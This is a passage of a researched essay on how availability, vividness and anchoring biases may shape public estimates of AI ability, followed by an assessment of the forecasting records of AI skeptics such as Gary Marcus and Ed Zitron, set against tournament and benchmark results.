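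Lewandowsky and Smith (1983) got the same result in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, then varied how memorable the names were. After seeing the names of 40 famous men and 30 unknown women, participants estimated that 64% were men, but the true share was 57%. The error disappeared with a similar list that showed each unknown name three times. In a later experiment with equal numbers of men and women, showing each unknown name five times reversed the error, and participants estimated that the unknown names made up 53% of the list. They had been told to count each name only once. If memory for AI errors works the same way, someone who sees one clip reposted five times will overestimate how many different errors there are.

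In another of the 1973 experiments, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V occur more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, the Many Labs 3 project found the same error among about 2,900 people in 2016.

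The replication confirms the error but not the explanation for it. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman picked their five letters from those eight. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common at the start of a word, and answered accordingly, would get all five wrong without trying to think of examples.

### Dramatic causes of death

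Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied frequencies that people pick up over a lifetime. They gave 111 college students pairs of causes of death and asked which one killed more people in the United States:

| More common cause | Less common cause | Actual ratio | Students who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% |
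| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% |
| All diseases | All accidents | 15.4 | 57% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 20.9 | 42% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% |

On average, the students thought that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that dramatic deaths get too much publicity and are easily remembered, while "quiet killers" get too little attention. They also found that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Participants who were told about these biases and asked to avoid them did no better.

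The study by Lichtenstein and colleagues became a standard example of how news coverage distorts people's sense of risk. But Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that they never tested statistically whether people overestimated dramatic causes more than others. Pachur tested this with their data and data from two later studies, in Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries. American newspapers, for example, reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide was 23% less common. Yet only the American participants overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. Across the three studies, the evidence favored the absence of such a difference by about seven to one.

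The number of deaths from each cause that people could recall in their own social circles predicted their estimates much better. Pachur concludes that people do not simply use whatever comes to mind, and may discount examples from sources they consider unrepresentative, such as the news. His analysis compares only how people rank the causes, so it could miss subtler distortions. He adds that news coverage may still affect how much people worry.

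This is the best reason to doubt that viral clips greatly affect people's estimates of AI errors. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen many of its answers and probably hears about friends' experiences too. If people judge chatbots as they judge causes of death, daily users will rely on those experiences and mostly ignore the clips. People who never use a chatbot are more like the participants who had only a list of names, so the clips may affect their estimates more. Both predictions are inferences, since none of these experiments involved AI.

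Personal experience is also a worse guide to AI capability than to how common different causes of death are. In all three of Pachur's data sets, deaths in people's social circles tracked the national statistics better than media coverage did. But if someone's friends all use free chatbots, which may run on outdated models, their experiences are a poor sample of what the strongest systems do, and that person can misjudge frontier AI even while ignoring every viral clip.

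### Which errors people share

Since people mostly post answers that are funny, alarming or impressive, a feed can fill up with errors even if errors are very rare.

If a chatbot answers a billion queries a day and one answer in a million is absurd, it gives 1,000 absurd answers a day. If users post one in 50 of those, 20 new screenshots appear daily, which is enough to fill a feed that shows none of the 999,999,000 answers that weren't absurd.

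Now suppose that one answer in 100 is absurd, or ten million a day. Someone with time for 20 screenshots still sees 20, though they may be funnier because there are more to choose from. A full feed is therefore no better evidence of the rate than a single clip. People can easily tell the two rates apart from their own use. At 20 queries a day, the average wait for an absurd answer is 137 years at the lower rate and five days at the higher one.

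The number of posts is also a poor guide to progress. If the company cuts the error rate by 90% while use grows tenfold, the chatbot still gives 1,000 absurd answers a day.

A lack of new examples can be more informative. If people stop posting a famous error, such as the advice to walk to the car wash, newer models have probably learned to answer that question, although people may also have grown tired of the joke.

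The errors people share may also be the kind they remember best. McDaniel and Einstein, in *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid*, found that people recalled bizarre images better than common ones when they saw both kinds together, but not when each person saw only one kind. A chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash stands out among hundreds of sensible answers, but it would stand out less on a forum that collects only AI blunders.

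### Whether vividness persuades

Experiments have had trouble confirming that vivid information persuades better, even though it seems obvious that a funny video will influence people more than a table of error rates. According to Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and called the effect "weak if existent at all".

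Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. The experiments compared plain messages with vivid ones, which used features such as pictures, personal stories or concrete language. Vivid messages shifted attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones. If attitudes are normally distributed, a random person who got the vivid message would be more favorable than a random person who got the plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

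When Blondé and Girandola removed outliers, the effect was still statistically significant but fell to 0.17, or about 55% in the same comparison, though they write that their findings were unchanged. Even 0.17 may be too high, because they had to leave out studies that reported a nonsignificant result without giving the averages. Vividness had a larger effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message, which fits the availability account, but only eight of the experiments on attitudes had measured memory.

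Vividness can also weaken a message. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, made messages seem incidental, so that people had little reason to pay attention. The vivid versions were less memorable and less persuasive than the plain ones, apparently because the colorful details distracted from the argument. People scrolling through a feed probably pay about as little attention. But the timer clip has no argument for the joke to distract from, so this result may not apply to it.

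Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) analyzed 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* and found that whether people are persuaded more by an anecdote or a statistic depends on emotional engagement. Anecdotes had more influence when the issue involved a severe threat, a health problem or the person's own interests, while statistics had more influence when little was at stake or the issue affected other people. A clip of an AI getting a stranger's running time wrong belongs in the second group, so a good statistic should persuade viewers more than the clip does. However, clips rarely come with a failure rate, so viewers usually have only the anecdote. Someone who is afraid of losing their job to AI may also find the same clip much more engaging, and reassuring.

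Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, even though it changed their attitudes no more. The common belief that funny clips mislead the public about AI could be partly the same illusion, since a clip can be popular because people enjoy it, without changing their minds.

### Anchors and first impressions

In *anchoring*, a first number or impression pulls later estimates toward it. In the best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

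Anchoring has replicated well. In 2014, the first Many Labs project found large anchoring effects in dozens of samples. The anchors were true but unhelpful hints, such as that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, so the results are better evidence about anchors that seem relevant than about random numbers.

People can also produce an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product written in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so those who started with small numbers gave lower estimates. Both groups guessed far too low because they adjusted their early result too little for how quickly the product grows.

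Someone who first used chatbots when they could not add reliably may expect too little of later systems, much as people who start with 1 × 2 × 3 tend to underestimate the full product. The analogy is loose, because the multiplication problem has a known answer and a five-second limit, while people can spend years revising their opinion of AI.

Relying on a first impression is also more reasonable than relying on a numerical anchor. The number on a wheel of fortune has no bearing on the United Nations, so people should ignore it. A first experience with a chatbot is evidence about that chatbot, and becomes misleading only when the product changes. Suppose an assistant completed 10 of 20 tasks correctly for someone in 2023 and 19 of 20 in 2026. Averaging all 40 gives a success rate of 72.5%. That would be a sensible estimate if the assistant had stayed the same, but it is much too low if its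 maker has since replaced the model.

Slow revision makes the problem worse. Biswas and colleagues found it within a single session, but their experiment did not measure how long a first impression of AI lasts over months or years.

### When in a sequence the error comes

An early error should damage trust most if first impressions dominate, but a late error should do more damage if people give more weight to the latest evidence, which psychologists call a *recency* effect. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this with 364 people. Participants acted as either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children, and watched an AI system classify 14 images.

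In most groups the system raised one false alarm, which was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. The other groups saw no errors. Afterward, everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

The timing of an error alone made little difference to trust, which averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a serious error on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor one there. Significant differences between individual groups appeared only in the military setting.

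Participants' comments suggest why an early error might matter less than a late one. One person who saw the system fail on the first image and then get the rest right wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". When the error came on the last image, participants saw no later successes that could have improved their opinion.

Freel and colleagues attribute the damage from late errors to recency, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They divided the participants among 16 groups, with only about 23 in each. The significant differences they list compare a serious late error with minor errors or no errors. None of these comparisons is with the same serious error at the start, which would separate the effect of timing from that of severity. The participants also gave their ratings right after the last image, when a late error was freshest in their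 minds.

Experiments with robots conflict on whether early or late errors damage trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one in which people trusted a robot less if it failed at the end of a task than if it failed early or midway. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors at the beginning damaged trust more than those at the end. On current evidence, a late error is most likely to outweigh earlier impressions when it is serious, the session is short and people judge the system immediately afterward. The effect of an early error is more likely to last if the error is severe enough that later successes do not make up for it.

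The experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect from harmless, funny errors. In its lower-stakes social media setting, the timing and severity of the error made no significant difference between groups. A made-up running time harms nobody, and someone who watches a clip of it has not been relying on the system. If recency did matter here, a viral clip would be more damaging than the same error in the middle of an ordinary conversation, because the clip usually ends with the error and viewers do not see the system recover.

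Weighting recent evidence heavily can also be sensible when a product changes every few months, because last week's answers are a better guide than those from two years ago. That weighting is a mistake in an experiment where the classifier stays the same for all 14 images.

### Comparing beliefs with measured ability

Showing that the public underestimates AI requires comparing what people believe a system can do with what it actually does. Availability and anchoring do not show underestimation on their own. Polls that ask whether people trust AI, or expect to benefit from it, cannot provide the comparison, because such questions have no correct answer.

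In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's score was almost exactly right. So at least for school mathematics, there was no general underestimate that viral errors could have caused. However, participants earned a bonus for accuracy, and they were asked about a consumer product rather than the strongest system of the time.

A better test could be modeled on the studies of causes of death. Researchers could choose about 40 everyday tasks, measure how often a particular chatbot fails at each one, and count the posts that show each failure. They would then ask people to estimate the failure rates and to report how often they, or people they know, have seen each failure. If posts distort judgment, estimates should rise with the number of posts even among tasks with the same true failure rate and the same personal experience. If Pachur's result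 also holds for AI, personal experience will explain the estimates and the number of posts will explain little more.

The same survey could include a question about the company's strongest model, which few participants would have used. The posts might affect those answers more, since participants would have less experience of their own to rely on.

### Impressive demonstrations

Availability and anchoring can just as easily make people expect too much. Companies choose which successes to announce, much as users choose which failures to post. Anyone who remembers only the problems that OpenAI's model solved in October 2026 will overestimate its chance of solving the next one. Readers can correct for this only because OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model attempted.

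Vivid successes may even influence people more than vivid errors do. In the meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola, vivid messages changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, although most of the experiments concerned health or advertising. A video of a robot folding laundry is vivid in the same way as an advertisement, and viewers cannot tell how many takes it needed.

A demonstration can also give people a high first impression of a system. This is easier to correct than a low one, at least for people who check their results, because they will use the system and find its mistakes. Someone who expects nothing from the system may never try it again, and can keep that low opinion however much the system improves, since their only new evidence is what other people choose to post.

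## The forecasting record of capability skeptics

A *capability skeptic* is someone who publicly predicts that AI systems will not soon do some stated thing. This excludes people who laugh at a chatbot and never use it again, because they have made no prediction that anyone can check. Several critics of AI have put their predictions in writing, and enough deadlines have passed to compare them with events. Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron, two of the most prominent critics, are capability skeptics who also doubt that AI companies will make money. These are separate positions, so a fair assessment has to score them separately.

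### Rules for scoring a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast without a date and a test that both sides accept. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them in public every year since, including in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks 2025).

Similar-sounding claims can require different tests. "AI cannot do X" is false as soon as one system does X once, however often others fail. Testing "AI will not be reliable at X" requires a failure rate, because even a reliable system sometimes fails. "No general AI by year Y" depends on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people have never agreed on. Roughly, it means a system that can do any mental work a person can. Business predictions depend on revenue, profits and share prices, which can fall while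 the models improve.

Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen within a year usually scores well, because dramatic events are rare in any single year. The *Brier score*, a common measure, shows how well. For each question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose there are 20 possible breakthroughs and one of them happens. A forecaster who gave each of them 3% averages 0.048, while one who gave each 25% averages 0.088. The first forecaster wins without having any idea which breakthrough was coming. Someone who gave 60% to the right one and 5% to the others would average 0.010.

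A long run of correct predictions can be misleading. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, a person who predicts every January that it won't happen will be right about 90% of the time. The event still has a 65% chance of happening within ten years.

Real tournaments show the same advantage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants in a large 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review that grades its own predictions, avoids forecasts of no change because they "would score well and say nothing".

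### Gary Marcus

#### The GPT-2 questions

In January 2020, Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published a set of easy questions that GPT-2, then OpenAI's best-known language model, got wrong. He treated the model as an expensive test of the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from data. He concluded that the idea had failed the test and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

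Gary Marcus provides the clearest case of a prominent skeptic drawing a large conclusion from errors on easy questions. GPT-3 could answer most of the questions he had used. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then found new ones that it got wrong, including one where it had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-4 could later answer most of those.

The blogger Scott Alexander used this history in 2022 to predict that OpenAI would soon fix many flaws in its image generator, DALL-E. Marcus replied that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but only because they had been trained on more text. He argued that they still had no internal model of the world, so anyone who tried could break them. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given a day with GPT-4, would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

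Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it, but he disputed the inference from the errors. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many and did noticeably better. The human brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate that Alexander himself calls irresponsible. He argued that if a much smaller system reasons badly and a larger one reasons less badly, nobody can conclude that a still larger one will never reason well. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, since a child can make silly mistakes without missing a part of the brain, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

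The argument about the trend holds up, although one child proves little. An error at one model size is weak evidence of a permanent limit when errors have become rarer with each increase in size. The trend doesn't show that the improvement will continue, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on whether a larger model of the same kind could learn to model the world. Marcus also objected to Alexander's summary, saying he had never claimed that GPT's performance "proves" anything so sweeping (Astral Codex Ten, *Open Thread 228*).

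Alexander ended with five forecasts, each with a probability:

| Alexander's forecast | Probability | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model that even Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Met in substance |
| By 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Open |
| The first widely accepted AGI will descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
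| It will also do without deliberately added symbolic components of the kind Marcus favors | 66% | Open |
| It will need no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | Open |

The forecast about embarrassing errors has three years left, and results so far vary by test. One model did better than the human raters on Li and colleagues' paired everyday questions, but the best model on SaliTrap still fell for 45% of the traps.

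Marcus would have won the bet with GPT-4, and could win it with any model released since, because "lots of failures" doesn't specify a failure rate. Alexander was right that particular failures go away. Predicting only that errors will remain is a safe claim about reliability, but skeptics who treat this year's errors as a limit on next year's models have usually been wrong.

Differences between free and paid models have also made it harder to judge frontier capability from everyday errors. In early 2025 Marcus reported that ChatGPT made mistakes in simple tables, such as one of US states by income. He had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. Another user gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and it listed all 50 states.

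#### Sixteen out of seventeen

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive, that hallucinations (confident false statements) and "reasoning flubs" would persist, that agents would be endlessly hyped but stay unreliable, and that AI would replace few if any radiologists. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

Most of these predictions seem to have come true. But nine of the 16 are that something "will continue", and most of the rest are that something will not happen or will stay small. Many have no threshold, so two people could agree on every fact about AI agents in 2025 and still disagree on whether the agents were "far from reliable". Marcus also scored the predictions himself.

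A cautious forecast can still be useful if influential people are predicting the opposite. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus quoted him and disagreed, and Marcus's forecast was the more accurate of the two. Marcus also tied a prediction to a set of demanding tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He predicted that no system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025, and by his count none did.

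His tally leaves out the predictions he was less sure of, including the most informative one. He suggested, with low confidence, that models in 2025 might be "quite good" at tasks for which companies could generate high-quality training data but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere, with no across-the-board leap. This prediction anticipated the uneven abilities of later models, and the role of checkable tasks in producing that unevenness, better than most optimistic forecasts did, but it badly understated how good the models would become at mathematics.

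His predictions about investment have been less accurate. He doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, but it then raised one at a valuation above $150 billion, and he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". He then wrote, with medium confidence, that valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025.

#### The predictions for 2026

Marcus made six predictions for 2026 and added a seventh, that they would be less accurate than his previous set. With less than four weeks of the year left, his forecast of no AGI will probably hold, since the best systems still misread clocks and AI agents still issue incorrect refunds.

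He was right that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

Marcus also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". Share prices so far don't fit that prediction. AI stocks dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, but The Next Web reported in November that the Nasdaq had set its record that October. Marcus had added that valuations might rise before they fell, so almost no outcome would count against him. His predictions that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on alternatives to language models would "escalate", contain no quantity that anyone could check.

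#### The 2,218 claims

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, published by davegoldblatt in March 2026, is the largest audit of Marcus's record. It describes a dataset of 2,218 testable claims from 474 Substack posts. Among the claims with checkable evidence, more were right than wrong, and Marcus did best when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

Language models did the scoring, however, and nobody checked all of their scores. In an online discussion reproduced on Frontpage, davegoldblatt said the main figures came from Claude, which scored each claim without a published table of evidence. ChatGPT produced a separate, more conservative assessment based on AI companies' own documents. The two sets of scores matched on the clearest groups of claims but differed on borderline ones. When a reader pressed the point, davegoldblatt conceded that language models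 were scoring claims about language models, and had no clean answer to that problem.

Another reader raised a further problem with counting every claim equally. Suppose a writer makes nine accurate remarks about chatbot errors and uses them to support a tenth claim, that the technology has reached its limit. If the tenth claim is wrong, the writer still scores 90%, although readers may remember only the conclusion. Many of the 2,218 claims also describe AI as it was when Marcus wrote. Someone can be very good at spotting faults in current products without being able to predict how long those faults will last.

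### Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, is best known for arguing that AI is a financial bubble, but he has also made strong claims about what the models would never do. In March 2024, he wrote in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* that AI could do "not that much, and not much more in the future". He also wrote that nobody could fix hallucinations and that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would not make movies. That summer he wrote that generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing", according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*.

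In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked how Zitron's predictions about AI had turned out. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of the predictions, without asking for wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped claims that no event could refute or that were bound to be true. For instance, Luu found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, which it did, but a popular online list of Zitron's failures recorded this as a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within two years.

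A list compiled by ChatGPT is not a random sample. Luu is also openly scornful of Zitron and expects his own post to contain errors. But Luu doesn't work for an AI lab or a supplier to one, and he has criticized optimists just as harshly.

#### Claims about capability

Luu found that Zitron's predictions about capability were wrong, as was the reasoning behind them. Zitron argued that hallucination rates would fall no further and that this would keep AI at its 2024 level. But Luu had noted in 2024 that a programmer could run a model in a loop until its code compiled and passed its tests. The tests reject the model's mistakes, as a proof checker does in mathematics, so AI could have kept improving even if Zitron had been right about hallucination rates.

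Some of his statements described the present rather than predicting the future, so Luu did not score them. In December 2024 he described generative AI products as "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he called the models "basically the same as they were a year ago". The 2025 benchmark figures below show how wrong the later statement was.

#### Claims about business

In a March 2024 essay, Zitron gave AI "three quarters to prove itself". After that, he expected falling use to severely reduce the revenues of the largest technology companies. According to Luu, Microsoft's revenue instead grew by 15% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, and Meta's grew by 22% in each year. Zitron also thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

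Zitron's more recent predictions are harder to score. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* points out that Luu documents wrong predictions up to November 2025, and that most later ones either cannot be tested or have not come due. The Argument describes a similar shift in Zitron's case against the AI companies. In 2024 he quoted firms that weren't using AI or earning anything from it. By 2026 many firms were doing both, and he increasingly alleged that OpenAI and Anthropic were misreporting their revenue.

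None of this refutes a more careful argument that AI is a bubble. The Argument cites an Epoch AI analysis that found OpenAI earned money by serving GPT-5, but not enough to recover the model's development costs before a successor replaced it. AI companies could go bankrupt this way while their models kept improving. Luu notes that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, people would still have the models that exist now. A crash would therefore support Zitron's claims about finance, but his claims about capability would still be wrong.

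#### How much rested on easy errors

Zitron's forecasts relied less on easy errors than Marcus's GPT-2 essay did. In a 2024 podcast, Zitron named four "intractable problems" for generative AI: energy, computing power, training data, and hallucinations, including "horrible mistakes in images". Users would see only the hallucinations on a screen. Drawing on several hundred thousand words of his recent work, The Argument describes the easy questions that models fail as embellishment to an economic case.

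Zitron's 2024 essay clearly mistakes a selected failure for the general rule in one case. Citing the Boston Consulting Group experiment, he writes that consultants who used GPT-4 performed 23% worse than those who did not. That figure matches the drop on the brand case, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong. He doesn't mention the shoe tasks, on which GPT-4 improved the consultants' work.

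### Forecasters without a public position

Marcus and Zitron have audiences who expect them to be skeptical. Finding out whether skeptics forecast unusually badly requires forecasts by people with less of a public position to defend.

#### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI or other fields and some of them *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, notes that the organizers rewarded accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The table shows what probability each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

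| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A skeptic who had called an Olympiad gold medal impossible would have a Brier score of 1.00 on that question. The superforecasters' score works out to 0.95 and the experts' to 0.84, which is hardly better, even though these forecasters had excellent records and a reason to be careful.

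Viral chatbot errors cannot have caused this, because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. General distrust of new technology doesn't explain it either, because the same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Paid forecasters in an earlier contest, in 2021, also underestimated progress. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. However, they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist images altered to fool them. Marcus's distinction between being capable and being dependable would have helped them with that forecast.

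#### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. The website AI Digest then asked 421 people, mostly its own followers, to predict how AI would do in 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows how much of the actual improvement the median forecaster expected.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result | Share of the gain expected |
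|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Most of the median forecasts were close. The exception was Cybench, where forecasters underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI suspects, based on the reasons some of them gave, that they paid too little attention to the existing trend and expected companies not to publicize high hacking scores.

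A forecast of no change would have done terribly on every one of these benchmarks, because scores were already moving fast. Such forecasts work well for questions about rare events, such as whether AGI will arrive in a given year. Marcus's 2025 list consists mostly of questions of this kind, which helps explain how he scored 16 out of 17 by his own count in a year when the best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold.

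Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

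#### Results from 2026

In mid-January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published ten forecasts for the year. They put AI systems' chance of managing each of five tasks by December at about 80%, and each of five harder tasks at about 20%. If those probabilities are right, AI systems should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

By mid-August, AI had roughly reached that total with four and a half months to spare. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, which required solving its hardest problem. Claude had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and AI could probably produce a simple visual novel from a short prompt. Among the harder tasks, the author counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved "in spirit" because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it might not be able to write up the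 results well. No system was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could organize a child's birthday party.

The author concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Two AI models helped judge the results, a weakness the audit shares with the Marcus dataset. The author also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. The results are still informative because mathematics advanced much faster than a forecast that some of the author's colleagues had thought too bullish, while everyday logistics, which depend on reliability and judgment, were only about on schedule.

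Professional forecasters may still be underestimating AI capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts on a hard programming benchmark were low, even though earlier forecasts had proved too low. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected the best system to score at least 60% by 2030.

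### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Many optimistic predictions have not come true on time. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that this had not happened by September. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists. Luu notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted unlimited human lifespans by 2011, and that supporters credit Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a set of predictions, though Luu could confirm only 7% of them.

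Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 29 failed forecasts by 29 people, 12 of them made between 2016 and 2025. The recent ones are mostly about self-driving cars, jobs, agents and AGI. The compilers picked forecasts because they had failed, so the list can't show how often optimists are wrong. It does suggest that when optimists are wrong, they usually get the direction right but set too short a deadline or claim too much.

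The State of AI Report comes closer to giving a hit rate, because its authors grade all of their one-year predictions. Of the 69 they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct ones. These figures aren't comparable to Marcus's 16 out of 17, because the authors deliberately choose events that are unlikely in any given year.

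Their misses were mostly about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. In a July 2026 analysis that allowed half credit, they scored 75% on predictions about what companies would build and sell and 38% on predictions about investment. They say their worst recent miss was a skeptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would tail off because the robots had no real market. Marcus had made much the same mistake about investors in OpenAI.

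### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of speculation. Marcus called it "underwhelming" and noted that it had not solved hallucinations. By the end of the year, he thought many people would agree that making models larger had reached diminishing returns, and he was astonished at how far opinion had shifted within a few months.

People may have been disappointed partly because they compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's most recent models rather than with GPT-4, which dated from March 2023. OpenAI had released several models in between, including o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% when the company announced it in December 2024. Much of the progress since GPT-4 had therefore reached the public before GPT-5 did. When companies release models every few months, each one can seem like a small improvement even if the total improvement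 is large.

AI kept improving in the year after GPT-5's launch, contradicting those who took the launch as a sign that progress was ending. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, overtook GPT-5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Models also got much better at reading clocks, and AI progressed from Olympiad problems to famous open problems.

The complaint about reliability held up much better. Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of AI agents improved far more slowly than their accuracy. Readers who concluded from GPT-5 that chatbots would keep making things up were right.

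Marcus can also defend a narrow version of his claim about size. He has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with *symbolic* methods, programs that follow explicit rules. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis ended in a proof that Lean, a purely symbolic program, could check. In the discussion of the Marcus dataset, one critic argued that AI agents, which pair a language model with code and tools, are already the hybrid he has been asking for. If so, he was partly right about what was needed and wrong about how soon it would work. His phrase "diminishing returns" would then apply only to neural networks, though readers could easily take it to mean the whole field.

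### Which claims failed

Nobody has asked skeptics, optimists and neutral forecasters the same questions and scored their probabilities, so there is no proper ranking. The closest comparison comes from the AI Digest survey, in which people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The more cautious group forecast the next year slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few of its members were skeptics in Marcus's sense.

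On the available evidence, skeptics were most wrong when they said that AI had reached a limit. The superforecasters of 2022 also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so the error was not unique to skeptics, and most of it needs an explanation other than AI's funny mistakes. Zitron differed from the superforecasters in his certainty. A forecaster who gives an event a 2% chance at least allows for being wrong, and can revise the estimate when the next model comes out.

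Skeptics have been largely right that AI would remain unreliable and that AGI would not arrive within a year or two. On those questions, Marcus was more accurate than Musk and the other optimists who set early dates. Almost everyone has made poor predictions about money. Zitron expected a collapse, Marcus misjudged investors, and even enthusiasts predicted barely half of the leading labs' actual revenue.

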